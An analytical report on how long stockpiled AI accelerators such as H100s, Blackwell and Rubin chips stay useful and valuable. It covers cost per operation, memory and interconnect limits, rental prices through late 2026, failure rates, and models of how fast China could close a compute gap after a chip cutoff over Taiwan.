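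Early tests on real models give similar results. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, compared CoreWeave's first Rubin results with current B300 racks. Rubin produced about twice as much text per megawatt when each user received up to 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, and about four times as much at 200. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack and an older model, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results. Nvidia claims up to 30 times as much on a newer test of AI agents, according to ServeTheHome. Ratios this large tend to appear at speeds so high that the older rack produces almost nothing, so they are a poor measure of its loss of value on ordinary work.

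All these losses occur only if newer chips are available to fill the building. If it has spare power, or if nobody can buy a Rubin, switching on an old H100 doesn't reduce the amount of computing the building can do.

### Cost per operation

SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company pays $1.17 an hour to own and run an H100 and $1.73 for a B200. Ibarra and colleagues estimate $3.57 for a Rubin chip. Rubin costs about three times as much per hour as an H100 but does almost nine times as many 8-bit operations in that time. An hour of 8-bit computing at one petaflop per second therefore costs about 59 cents on an H100, 38 cents on a B200 and 20 cents on Rubin.

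The order changes for 16-bit work, where the same hour costs $1.18 on an H100, 77 cents on a B200 and 89 cents on Rubin. A company that still used only 16-bit numbers would therefore save money by buying the older B200.

These costs include the purchase price, which the owner of a stockpile has already paid. Rubin can do an H100's 8-bit work for about 40 cents an hour. A buyer would compare that with $1.17 for the H100 and refuse to pay anything near the original price, but the owner would compare it with 11 cents of electricity plus the cost of space, staff and repairs, and might well keep running the chip. A stored accelerator therefore loses most of its resale value long before it stops being worth running.

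### Memory and the links between chips

When a model writes text for one user, the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits takes up 70 GB. If the chip reads all of them each time, its memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

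The limit is 48 tokens per second on an H100, 114 on a B200 and 274 on Rubin. Serving many users at once makes better use of each read, but without other techniques, no user receives text faster than this limit.

The H200 shows the effect of memory alone. It has the same processing speed and power as the H100, but its memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s instead of 3.35 TB/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. That raises the limit by 43%, to 69 tokens per second, an improvement that does not appear in a count of H100-equivalents.

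A chip's memory size determines the minimum number of chips required to run a model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Storing it requires six Rubin chips, eight B200s or 19 H100s, not counting the memory for users' conversations.

Those 19 H100s would not fit in one server, which holds eight. Within a server, each chip can send 450 GB per second to the others. Between servers, it uses a network connection of about 50 GB per second, a ninth of the speed. Newer racks avoid much of this delay because they connect 72 chips directly, at 900 GB per second for Blackwell and about 1,500 for Rubin. The difference matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which split their parameters into many specialised parts and send each token to only a few of them. When the parts are on different chips,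 data has to move between them constantly.

An owner cannot later plug old chips into a new rack, because the boards connect differently. Blackwell's connect to the rest of their tray partly through cables, while Rubin's use rigid connectors in different places, as Chu and colleagues describe. A reserve therefore has to include servers, switches and network cards of the same generation, which become outdated along with the chips.

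### New number formats

Nvidia advertises the B300 as 7.5 times as fast as the H100. That figure is the ratio of the B300's 15 petaflops with 4-bit numbers to the H100's 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, because the H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, the B300 is 2.5 times as fast. The remaining factor of three comes from using 4-bit numbers, so it applies only to models that still work well with them.

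Many models use 4-bit numbers, at least when they serve users. Nvidia reports that its 4-bit format, NVFP4, often loses less than about 1% in accuracy compared with 8-bit numbers and cuts memory use by a factor of about 1.8. An H100 can save memory by storing a model in 4 bits, but it gains no arithmetic speed because it has to convert the numbers to a longer format before calculating with them. In the 100-megawatt data centre, Rubin provides 1,400 exaflops of 4-bit computing. The H100's 144 exaflops are about a tenth of that, compared with a fifth when both chips use 8 bits.

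Rubin can also look up parameters in a small table, which cuts storage to 3.125 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 would then need four Rubin chips instead of six. Ibarra and colleagues caution that accuracy will depend on how well developers choose the values in the table.

How quickly an H100 becomes obsolete depends partly on which number formats AI developers use. Chu and colleagues see Rubin's design as a bet by Nvidia that most training and everyday use will move from 16-bit to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. If much of the work stays at 16 bits, older stock will keep more of its value than the advertised speeds imply.

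### Software support

Programmers get the best performance from an accelerator by using kernels, short programs written for its particular circuits. The fastest Hopper kernels do not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to write new ones. Blackwell's kernels run on Rubin but need further work to reach full speed. Ibarra and colleagues expect that many kernels will need rewriting again for Feynman.

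This gives a stock of Blackwell chips an advantage over a stock of Hopper chips. Until Feynman arrives in 2028, much of the software written for the newest Nvidia chips should start from code that Blackwell can use. The owner of a Hopper stock depends on developers to keep maintaining a separate set of kernels. Developers have good reason to do so while cloud companies still run many Hopper chips, but less reason as those companies replace them.

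Software can also make an old chip faster. CoreWeave claims that Rubin produces ten times as much text per megawatt as Blackwell, based on Blackwell results from 2025. Rubin's lead is considerably smaller when Blackwell runs software from July 2026. A chip stored over that year would benefit from the same improvements once its owner installed the new software, provided that others had kept developing it.

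### Dilution

Suppose a country holds a stock *S* and adds nothing to it, while the world's total capacity grows by a factor *G* each year. If the total is *T* today, it will be *T* × *G*^*t* after *t* years. The country's share is its stock divided by that total, so

*s*(*t*) = *S* ÷ (*T* × *G*^*t*) = *s*(0) ÷ *G*^*t*

where *s*(0) is the share at the start. The table follows a stock that starts at 10% of world capacity. It uses both the average growth since 2022, 3.3-fold a year, and the slower recent rate of about 2.5-fold.

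| Years after the last purchase | Share if *G* = 3.3 | Share if *G* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The share halves every seven months at the faster rate and every nine months at the slower one. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the country would have to buy one and a half times its existing stock within a year to keep its share steady, and then one and a half times the larger stock the year after.

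Better chips cause only part of this decline. A dollar buys 30% more computing each year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing implies that spending on chips rises about 1.9-fold. If chips stopped improving and spending kept rising at that rate, a 10% share would still fall to 5.2% in a year.

The result also depends on the unit of measurement. One Rubin chip counts as almost nine H100s in Epoch AI's 8-bit unit, but would count as about four if measured in 16-bit operations. As Rubin makes up more of the total, an older stock will seem to shrink faster in the published figures than it does for users who need 16-bit operations.

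Stored chips that still work can do as much as before. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could carry out a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days in 2023, and they could do the same in 2029. Dilution matters to an owner who wants to train a larger model than a rival, because the size the owner has to beat depends on the rival's capacity. It matters much less to a government that only needs to keep a given model answering a fixed number of requests. The owner's share also falls only if someone keeps adding chips. Otherwise, *G* in the formula is 1 and the share stays the same.

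### What storage does to the hardware

Heat, electric current and repeated warming and cooling do much of the damage to working electronics, and a stored chip avoids nearly all of it. Moisture, corroded contacts and static electricity can still harm it, so a reserve needs dry, sealed packaging and a steady temperature. Processor dies in a die bank need similar care. Finished servers have more parts that can deteriorate, such as clock batteries and the seals and hoses of liquid-cooled racks. Few owners have deliberately left expensive AI servers unused for years, so little is known about how many would start without repairs.

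Owners would find some faults only when they switched the machines on. Cables were the main point of failure when manufacturers assembled Blackwell racks, according to Chu and colleagues. Cables could also come loose when a rack is moved in or out of a warehouse. An owner could test every rack before storing it and switch on a sample each year, but would then need a powered and cooled room even for an idle reserve.

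Firmware, the built-in software that controls each component, becomes outdated in storage. A GB300 rack combines 72 accelerators with 36 ordinary processors, nine switches and 90 network devices. After several years in storage, all of them would need compatible firmware with current security fixes. If the cutoff also stopped downloads from Nvidia, the owner could install only what had been saved beforehand. A reserve should therefore include regularly updated copies of the firmware, drivers and programming tools.

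Support contracts can also run out during storage. Nvidia lists three years of hardware and software support for this rack. If the period starts at delivery, as is usual, a rack stored for three years would have no support left when it was unpacked. The owner could try to negotiate a later start or pay for an extension, but a promise of replacement parts is worth little if the parts come from the factories that have stopped shipping. Spare boards, pumps, cables and power supplies kept in the same warehouse would be more dependable.

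## How long do older accelerators stay useful in practice?

Few owners have stored AI servers for years, but cloud companies have rented out the same models since 2020. A chip in service can reach the end of its life when it breaks, when it earns less than it costs to run, or when its owner writes its value down to zero in the accounts. Investors and cloud companies have argued since late 2025 about how far apart those dates are.

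### The dispute over depreciation

A company that buys an accelerator for $30,000 spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. The yearly charge, called depreciation, is $5,000 if the company assumes six years and $10,000 if it assumes three. The assumption changes the company's reported profit but not the cash it spent.

Amazon raised the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020. By 2023, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all assumed six years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Among neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers to five years, citing the pace of AI development. Starting in January 2025, however, Meta raised its figure to five and a half years, which it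 expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, considers these depreciation schedules far too long. According to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), he estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and has called the practice a common form of fraud.

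Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, gives Microsoft as an example. If half of its roughly $80 billion in yearly AI spending buys computing hardware that lasts three years, each year's purchases lose about $13 billion in value annually, about twice what a six-year depreciation schedule would show.

If the company kept buying $40 billion of hardware every year, the gap between the two schedules would grow from $6.7 billion in the first year to $20 billion in the third, then shrink to zero by the sixth, when both would charge $40 billion a year. A schedule that is too long therefore postpones costs, and the gap lasts only while spending keeps rising. Spending has risen steeply, so Burry's total could be large even if the error in each chip's assumed life is modest.

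### Does an old chip find other work?

Kshirsagar puts the actual working life of an AI chip at one to three years, because newer chips make it uncompetitive and heavy use wears it out. Nvidia responds that older chips move to less demanding jobs. SiliconANGLE describes a cascade in which a chip trains new models for two years, answers users' requests for the next two, and then spends two more on work that can wait, such as analysing large batches of data. Although these stages total six years, SiliconANGLE expects the big cloud companies to settle on five. Many of the companies it covers are also its sponsors.

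Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a second essay by Kshirsagar from December 2025, questions whether enough buyers exist for the cascade to work. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and the market for used chips was a fraction of that. A new generation also arrives before buyers have absorbed the last one. The essay's main evidence is rental prices. H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10, and A100s rented for $1.35, which Kshirsagar took to be little more than the cost of running them.

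That reading is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' estimate that owning and running an H100 costs $1.17 an hour, of which electricity is only 11 cents. The A100's price also looks high for its age, since it rented for 64% as much as an H100 despite having less than a third of the H100's 16-bit speed.

Most of the direct evidence that older chips stay in use comes from people with an interest in the answer. The research firm Alpine Macro, quoted by Ma, says that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. CoreWeave's chief executive told CNBC in November 2025 that customers had booked all of its A100s, and that the company had rented a batch of H100s from an expired contract to a new customer at 95% of the original price.

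Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may also keep older chips in use, because a company can host them on whatever hardware it can rent cheaply. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, argues that demand for these models extends the life of older GPUs. Its report *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) finds that the cheapest open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one.

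### What an H100 has earned since 2023

Prices are a better test if they are the prices most customers pay. The $8 peak was for chips rented by the hour. Most rentals run under contracts of six months or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), and one-year contract rates never rose or fell as sharply as hourly rates.

The table compares the midpoint of the one-year range in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* with two forecasts. Both forecasts start from the spring 2023 rate and fall in a straight line, one reaching zero after six years and the other after three.

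| Date | One-year H100 rate, per hour | Six-year line | Three-year line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | $3.05 | $3.05 | $3.05 |
| Spring 2024 | $2.35 | $2.54 | $2.03 |
| Spring 2025 | $1.95 | $2.03 | $1.02 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.78 | $0.51 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | $1.53 | $0 |

H100 rental rates stayed above the six-year line until early 2024, then ran a little below it until October 2025, when they reached their low, still more than three times the three-year line. They then rose by almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. One-year contracts cost more than in spring 2024 but less than in 2023, when they ran from about $2.65 to $3.40, so CNAS's statement in May that H100s cost more to rent than several years earlier is only partly right.

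These rents don't fully justify the companies' depreciation schedules. If a chip's rent falls in a straight line to zero over six years, the chip earns 66% of its lifetime income in the first two and a half years. Depreciating it evenly over six years writes off only 42% of its cost by then. So before the shortage, an H100 could have been on course to work for six years and still have been overvalued on its owner's books.

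An H100 rented out from spring 2023 had probably paid for itself within three years. Three consecutive one-year contracts would have brought its owner about $64,000. CoreWeave paid roughly $30,000 for each of its H100s, by Kshirsagar's figures, and a share of the server would bring that to about $41,000. Networking, buildings and staff would add to the cost, but much of the rent in the fourth year would be profit.

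### Why scarcity raises the price of old chips

When new chips are easy to rent, customers have no reason to pay more for an old one than it would cost to do the same work on a new one. This sets a ceiling:

highest rent for the old chip = rent of the new chip × (speed of the old chip ÷ speed of the new chip)

A B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. In January 2026 a B200 rented for just under $5 an hour, so an H100 would match its price per unit of computing at just under $2. H100s did rent for that much, according to Silicon Data figures in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). By August the B200 had risen to between $5.50 and $5.80, which raised the matching H100 price to about $2.25, but H100s rented for nearly $3. Customers were paying about 30% more for the same amount of computing on the older chip.

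The ceiling no longer applied because many customers could not get a B200. In March, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When it asked providers for just 64 Hopper chips, half had none available. AI developers were renewing their H100 contracts, some of which now run through 2028, so those chips did not return to the market. Some training work is also cheapest on H100s.

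Memory prices made the shortage worse. Contract prices for one common type of server memory were on course to reach about five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new data-centre capacity because it no longer looked profitable.

According to CNAS, Meta extended the planned life of some older data centres because it could not buy new servers as fast as its demand was growing. This is weak evidence of how long accelerators last, because the decision covers whole data centres, which also hold ordinary servers. But it shows that a large owner kept machines it had planned to retire once replacements were hard to get.

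### From the summer peak to December 2026

H100 rental prices held up well into the autumn. Nebius raised its hourly price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Most customers pay well below advertised prices like this one. In mid-October, an index of actual neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

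Shares in AI companies were falling by then, with neoclouds among the hardest hit, but rents had not fallen. Using Ornn's data, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and that the six-year-old A100 had also become more expensive to rent. Every model it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than straight-line depreciation over six years would predict, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI companies, but its H100 figure agrees with Silicon Data's and the transaction index.

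In the same data, H200 rents rose 160%. Since the H200 is an H100 with more memory, customers seem to have been paying mainly for that memory. A buyer choosing older chips for a reserve would also have reason to favor those with more memory.

In China, where customers cannot freely buy Nvidia's newer chips, one provider offered H100s for far longer, quoting 84,000 yuan a month for each eight-chip server on a five-year lease, according to *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, from the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). The lease would end in 2031, nine years after the H100's launch. The parties had not yet completed the contract, so these terms show what the seller hoped to get. In September a seller had asked 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*.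 At the quoted rent, a buyer would need about 40 months to recover that price, before running costs.

SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract rates for two newer chips, the B300 and GB300, had fallen 10% in a month, the first fall it had seen for many contracts. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out AI chips, replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed mattered little, but rising for large, well-connected blocks. IBTimes UK reported the exchange in *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

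Other reports describe a steeper fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. One executive said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's newest chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a summary in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Hourly B200 prices, which Ornn measures across many deals, fell less, by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

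Some of the sellers were AI companies that had rented more computing than they needed. Even so, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all described GPU rents as fairly stable in early December. The three firms' data come mostly from neoclouds and may miss changes at the largest cloud companies.

The November price falls were for Blackwell chips, and the last firm H100 price is October's $2.74 an hour. However, a large block of Hopper chips has since come onto the market. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Anthropic reportedly declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. That is 23% below the market price Ornn reported, but still about twice what an H200 cost in January.

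### How far the price could fall

If new chips become easy to rent again, they will again put a ceiling on the rent of old ones, and competition between cloud companies will lower it. SemiAnalysis' cost estimates imply that the 8-bit work an H100 does in an hour costs a cloud company about 76 cents on a B200 and 40 cents on Rubin. If cloud companies added 30% for profit, the ceiling on an H100's hourly rent would be about $1 when customers compared it with a B200, which is 64% below $2.74, and about 50 cents when they compared it with Rubin, which is 81% below. For 16-bit work, the rent might stay near $1, because Rubin has no cost advantage over the B200 there.

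Rental prices fell similarly when the previous shortage ended. H100s that had cost $8 an hour in 2023 were available for less than $2 on several resale markets by October 2024 (Cheah 2024, *$2 H100s*). One-year contract rates fell by only about a third over the same period, so owners with long contracts lost much less.

At 50 cents an hour, owners might keep their chips running but could sell them for very little. A government that filled a reserve at 2026 prices would be buying near the top of the market and could lose most of its money if the cutoff never came. If new supply stopped instead, the ceiling on old chips' prices would disappear again, and they could become more valuable than in 2026.

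### Failed chips and interrupted jobs

Rental prices show whether customers still want old chips, but not how many have broken. Kshirsagar cites an unnamed Google architect who expects a GPU to last one to two years, or three at most, at the 60% to 70% utilisation common in AI work.

Meta published some of the best data on this question in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its account of training a large language model. The company ran a job on 16,384 H100s and recorded every interruption over 54 days. It counted 419 unexpected ones, of which it attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory. Treating each of those 220 faults as a dead accelerator gives

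yearly failure rate = 220 ÷ (16,384 × 54 ÷ 365) ≈ 9%

The true rate of permanent loss is probably lower, because technicians can often clear a fault by resetting or repairing the hardware. Counting only the 148 faulty GPUs gives about 6%. If chips failed at a steady rate and lasted 18 months on average, Meta would have lost about 1,600 of them in those 54 days.

Fifty-four days is too short to rule out that chips wear out suddenly in their second or third year. Older chips still in service are better evidence. If nearly all such chips failed within three years, Google could not run seven-year-old TPUs at full utilisation and CoreWeave could not rent out its A100s. But neither company has published how many chips it had to replace, and early failures would not show up in utilisation figures, which cover only the chips still working.

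The other 199 interruptions had causes including software bugs, network equipment and unplanned maintenance. Altogether the job stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. Thousands of chips work in step to train a single model, so a fault in any one can halt the rest. Engineers then replace or bypass the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

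A separate Meta study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), followed two clusters of about 16,000 and 8,000 A100s for 11 months. The larger cluster had 6.5 server failures per thousand server-days and the smaller one 2.3, or about 2.4 and 0.9 a year for each eight-chip server. After most failures of this kind, the server is repaired and returned to service.

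Interruptions waste hours, but the owner of a reserve can limit them by saving work often and keeping a few servers on standby. Dead chips shrink the reserve permanently unless someone can supply replacements. At a failure rate of 6% to 9% a year, an owner of 100,000 H100s in constant use would need 6,000 to 9,000 spares for the first year.

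## What is an existing stock worth after new supply stops?

If an owner of 100,000 H100s lost 9% of them a year, the upper estimate from Meta's data, and could not buy spares, they would still have about 83,000 after two years. The value of those chips would depend mostly on whether anyone else could still buy new ones. They would be a small and outdated part of the world's computing capacity if a rival kept buying, but about as good as anything else in use if nobody could.

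### The same stock under two kinds of cutoff

China could face a one-sided cutoff, in which only China loses its imports, or a general cutoff, in which nobody outside China receives new chips. The table starts from Epoch AI's customs-based shares of world capacity, 10% for China and 72% for the United States. It assumes that every country loses 9% of its chips a year and that Chinese factories add 1.7% of the starting world total each year, roughly Huawei's output. In the one-sided case, it also assumes that world capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

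| Years after the cutoff | China's share, one-sided cutoff | China's share, general cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15% |

China owns the same chips in both columns. Its capacity grows by about a fifth over three years because its factories more than replace the chips that fail. In the one-sided cutoff, dilution still reduces its share to less than a tenth of what it was.

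*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that under a strict export ban, American buyers would obtain 31 times as much new computing capacity as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled. If smugglers diverted 4% of American chips, the ratio would drop to about 11.

A general cutoff would nearly stop obsolescence as well as dilution. Rubin needs TSMC's 3 nm process in Taiwan, so supply of the newest chips would stop first, and a Blackwell bought in 2025 could stay close to the best available for years. Working capacity might rise for a quarter or two while data centres installed chips already shipped. After that, the stock would shrink as hardware failed. Owners would strip dead servers for parts, and a missing power supply or cable could idle a working accelerator.

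### How much each side holds

Comparisons often give the United States about 74% of world capacity and China 15%. Those figures come from Epoch AI's list of large GPU clusters, as of May 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the same data and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. The customs-based shares of 72% and 10% are more recent.

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in the Chinese figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. That total would be about 2 million, a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide by then. Across the range of smuggling estimates, China's share would vary from about 8% to 15%.

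Other measures make China look stronger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. But this counts chips regardless of performance, and many of China's were weakened models that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% when measured by electric power. In the same ownership data, Chinese companies have just over 5% of computing capacity, so their chips use about twice as much power for the same work.

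World sales should reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If each country's share holds, the United States will have about 37 million and China 5.2 million. One percentage point of the world total will equal 520,000 H100-equivalents.

### How long a lead would last

Suppose side A has a stock *a* and receives no new chips. Side B has a smaller stock *b* and adds *f* each year. Both lose a fraction *d* of their chips a year. The gap between them then closes for two reasons. Attrition takes more chips from the larger stock, and B keeps adding new ones:

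yearly change in the gap = −*d* × gap − *f*

Starting from a gap of *a* − *b*, the gap after *t* years is

gap(*t*) = (*a* − *b* + *f*/*d*) × *e*^(−*dt*) − *f*/*d*

Setting this to zero gives the time *T* at which B catches up:

*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *d*(*a* − *b*)/*f*)

If *f* is 10 points a year and *d* is 0.09, the older shares of 74 and 15 give a logarithm of ln(1.531), or 0.426, so B catches up after 4.7 years. With the newer shares of 72 and 10, B catches up after 4.9 years.

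Without attrition, B would take 6.2 years to catch up. At 9% attrition, A loses about 6.5 points in the first year and B loses only 0.9, so attrition favours the side that has fewer chips but working factories. If chips failed at 20% a year because owners ran out of parts, B would catch up in four years.

The formula assumes that chips fail at a steady rate. If most accelerators wore out at, say, eight years, A would lose most of its stock then, while B would have younger chips. The two sides could also lose chips at different rates. IFP considers Huawei's systems less reliable than American ones, which would slow B down.

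### What Chinese factories could add

An *f* of 10 means 5.2 million H100-equivalents a year, about six times what Huawei makes. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia would sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output therefore corresponds to an *f* of about 1.7. If output stayed at that rate, China would need 16 years to catch up, and by then more than three-quarters of the American chips would have failed.

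IFP cites a Bernstein estimate that other Chinese companies together make about half as many accelerators as Huawei. Including their output would raise *f* to about 2.5 points and cut the catch-up time to 13 years.

But part of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory that a war would probably cut off. Epoch AI attributes about 430,000 of the 2026 chips to HBM stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and another 80,000 to newly smuggled HBM. The remaining 990,000 could use Chinese memory. Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they equal roughly 500,000 H100s, or one point a year.

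Output would not stay constant, however. If B's production grows at a continuous rate *g*, the formula keeps its shape, with *g* + *d* in place of *d*:

*T* = (1/(*g* + *d*)) × ln(1 + (*g* + *d*)(*a* − *b*)/*f*)

The table uses shares of 72 and 10 and 9% attrition. A yearly growth of 50% corresponds to a *g* of ln(1.5), or 0.41.

| Yearly growth in Chinese output | Starting at 0.5 million H100-equivalents a year | Starting at 0.9 million | Starting at 5.2 million |
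|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 years | 16 years | 4.9 years |
| 20% | 10.6 years | 8.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 7.0 years | 5.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 100% | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

The growth rate of China's chip output matters more than its current level, which is disputed. If output doubles every year, starting at 0.9 million chips instead of 0.5 million puts China only about eight months ahead.

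How fast China's AI chip output grows depends mainly on memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only starting to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM, around 1% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also projects that Huawei will fall from 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

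In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China has 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If a general cutoff began at the end of 2026 and Chinese output was 1 million in 2027 and 2028, about 4 million in 2029, and 12 to 18 million a year from 2030, China would catch up between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031. That is somewhat sooner than with a constant *f* of 10.

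A war would make that case much less likely. China still buys foreign lithography machines for its advanced chip plants, and those sales would presumably stop along with the chips. Chinese factories also waste many more of the dies they make. IFP estimated in October 2025 that 5% to 20% of dies work for Huawei's accelerators, compared with 60% to 80% for Blackwell. China could raise its output considerably by improving those yields, even without new machines.

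H100-equivalents may also be a poor measure of what the Chinese chips can do. The chips have a lot of memory bandwidth for their computing power, which would help when they generate text for users. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's instead of 1%. But training models on the chips is harder. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

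CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong target because China needs only enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the best in America. Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Google kept that share and China pooled all its chips, China would take 6.5 years to catch up with Google alone at Huawei's current output. But the American government could also pool its companies' chips. And Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is not yet on the American scale, with 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

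### What the United States could make without Taiwan

If A also adds *h* a year from factories outside Taiwan, only the difference between the two sides' output closes the gap:

*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *d*(*a* − *b*)/(*f* − *h*))

If *f* is 10, China catches up in 8.3 years instead of 4.9 when *h* is 5 points, and in 15 years when *h* is 8. If *h* is at least as large as *f*, China never catches up unless its output grows faster.

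If TSMC's Arizona plant handles 30,000 wafers a month, as Handel Jones estimates, it could make enough processor dies to match Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in about 20 days. Those H100-equivalents equal about 350,000 B200s, which need 700,000 working dies. At 60 dies per wafer and a 60% yield, that takes just under 20,000 wafers.

The dies would be hard to turn into accelerators, because that would take 2.8 million stacks of HBM, most of which would have to come from South Korea, and a packaging plant outside Taiwan. In a general cutoff, *h* could therefore be close to zero for the first months, while dies piled up in Arizona, and then exceed China's output once the United States had even a small packaging line running. American plans for such plants already exist, and their timing matters more to this calculation than another year's growth in the number of wafers.

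### Who would lose more from a war over Taiwan?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI "much more" than China's, because the West relies on Taiwan for its best chips, while China spends as much on its own chip industry every year as the whole US CHIPS Act provides. According to the paper, an invasion could reverse the West's lead in chips and even give China a decisive advantage in AI.

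*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that the United States might keep a good part of its lead, because China also gets much of its computing capacity from Taiwan's factories. In a war, Washington would almost certainly stop chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling, while American companies would still have TSMC's Arizona plant and whatever Intel could make. The essay's author is not a China expert and calls the argument mostly speculation.

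They are partly answering different questions. Without a war, world capacity would grow from 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to about 130 million a year later. A general cutoff would leave the United States with about 37% of the capacity it would otherwise have had by then, and China with about 43%. Hendrycks and colleagues would be right that the United States had lost more, at least in computing capacity, but it would still have six times as much as China.

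Whether China could go on to overtake the United States depends on how quickly its factories grow. At Huawei's current output, overtaking would take more than a decade. For the reversal that Hendrycks and colleagues fear to happen within about five years, China would have to double its output almost every year during a war, or get chips from elsewhere.

The date of the war also matters. The LessWrong essay is about a conflict in the next few years, while Hendrycks and colleagues cite the risk of an invasion over a decade. By the mid-2030s, China might have the memory and processor plants it lacks now. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that the United States becomes much more vulnerable if China frees itself from Taiwanese manufacturing significantly sooner than the United States does. Evidence from 2026 suggests that neither country has done so. Epoch AI estimates that China's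 economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's, but that figure covers all kinds of chips and is weak evidence about AI in particular.

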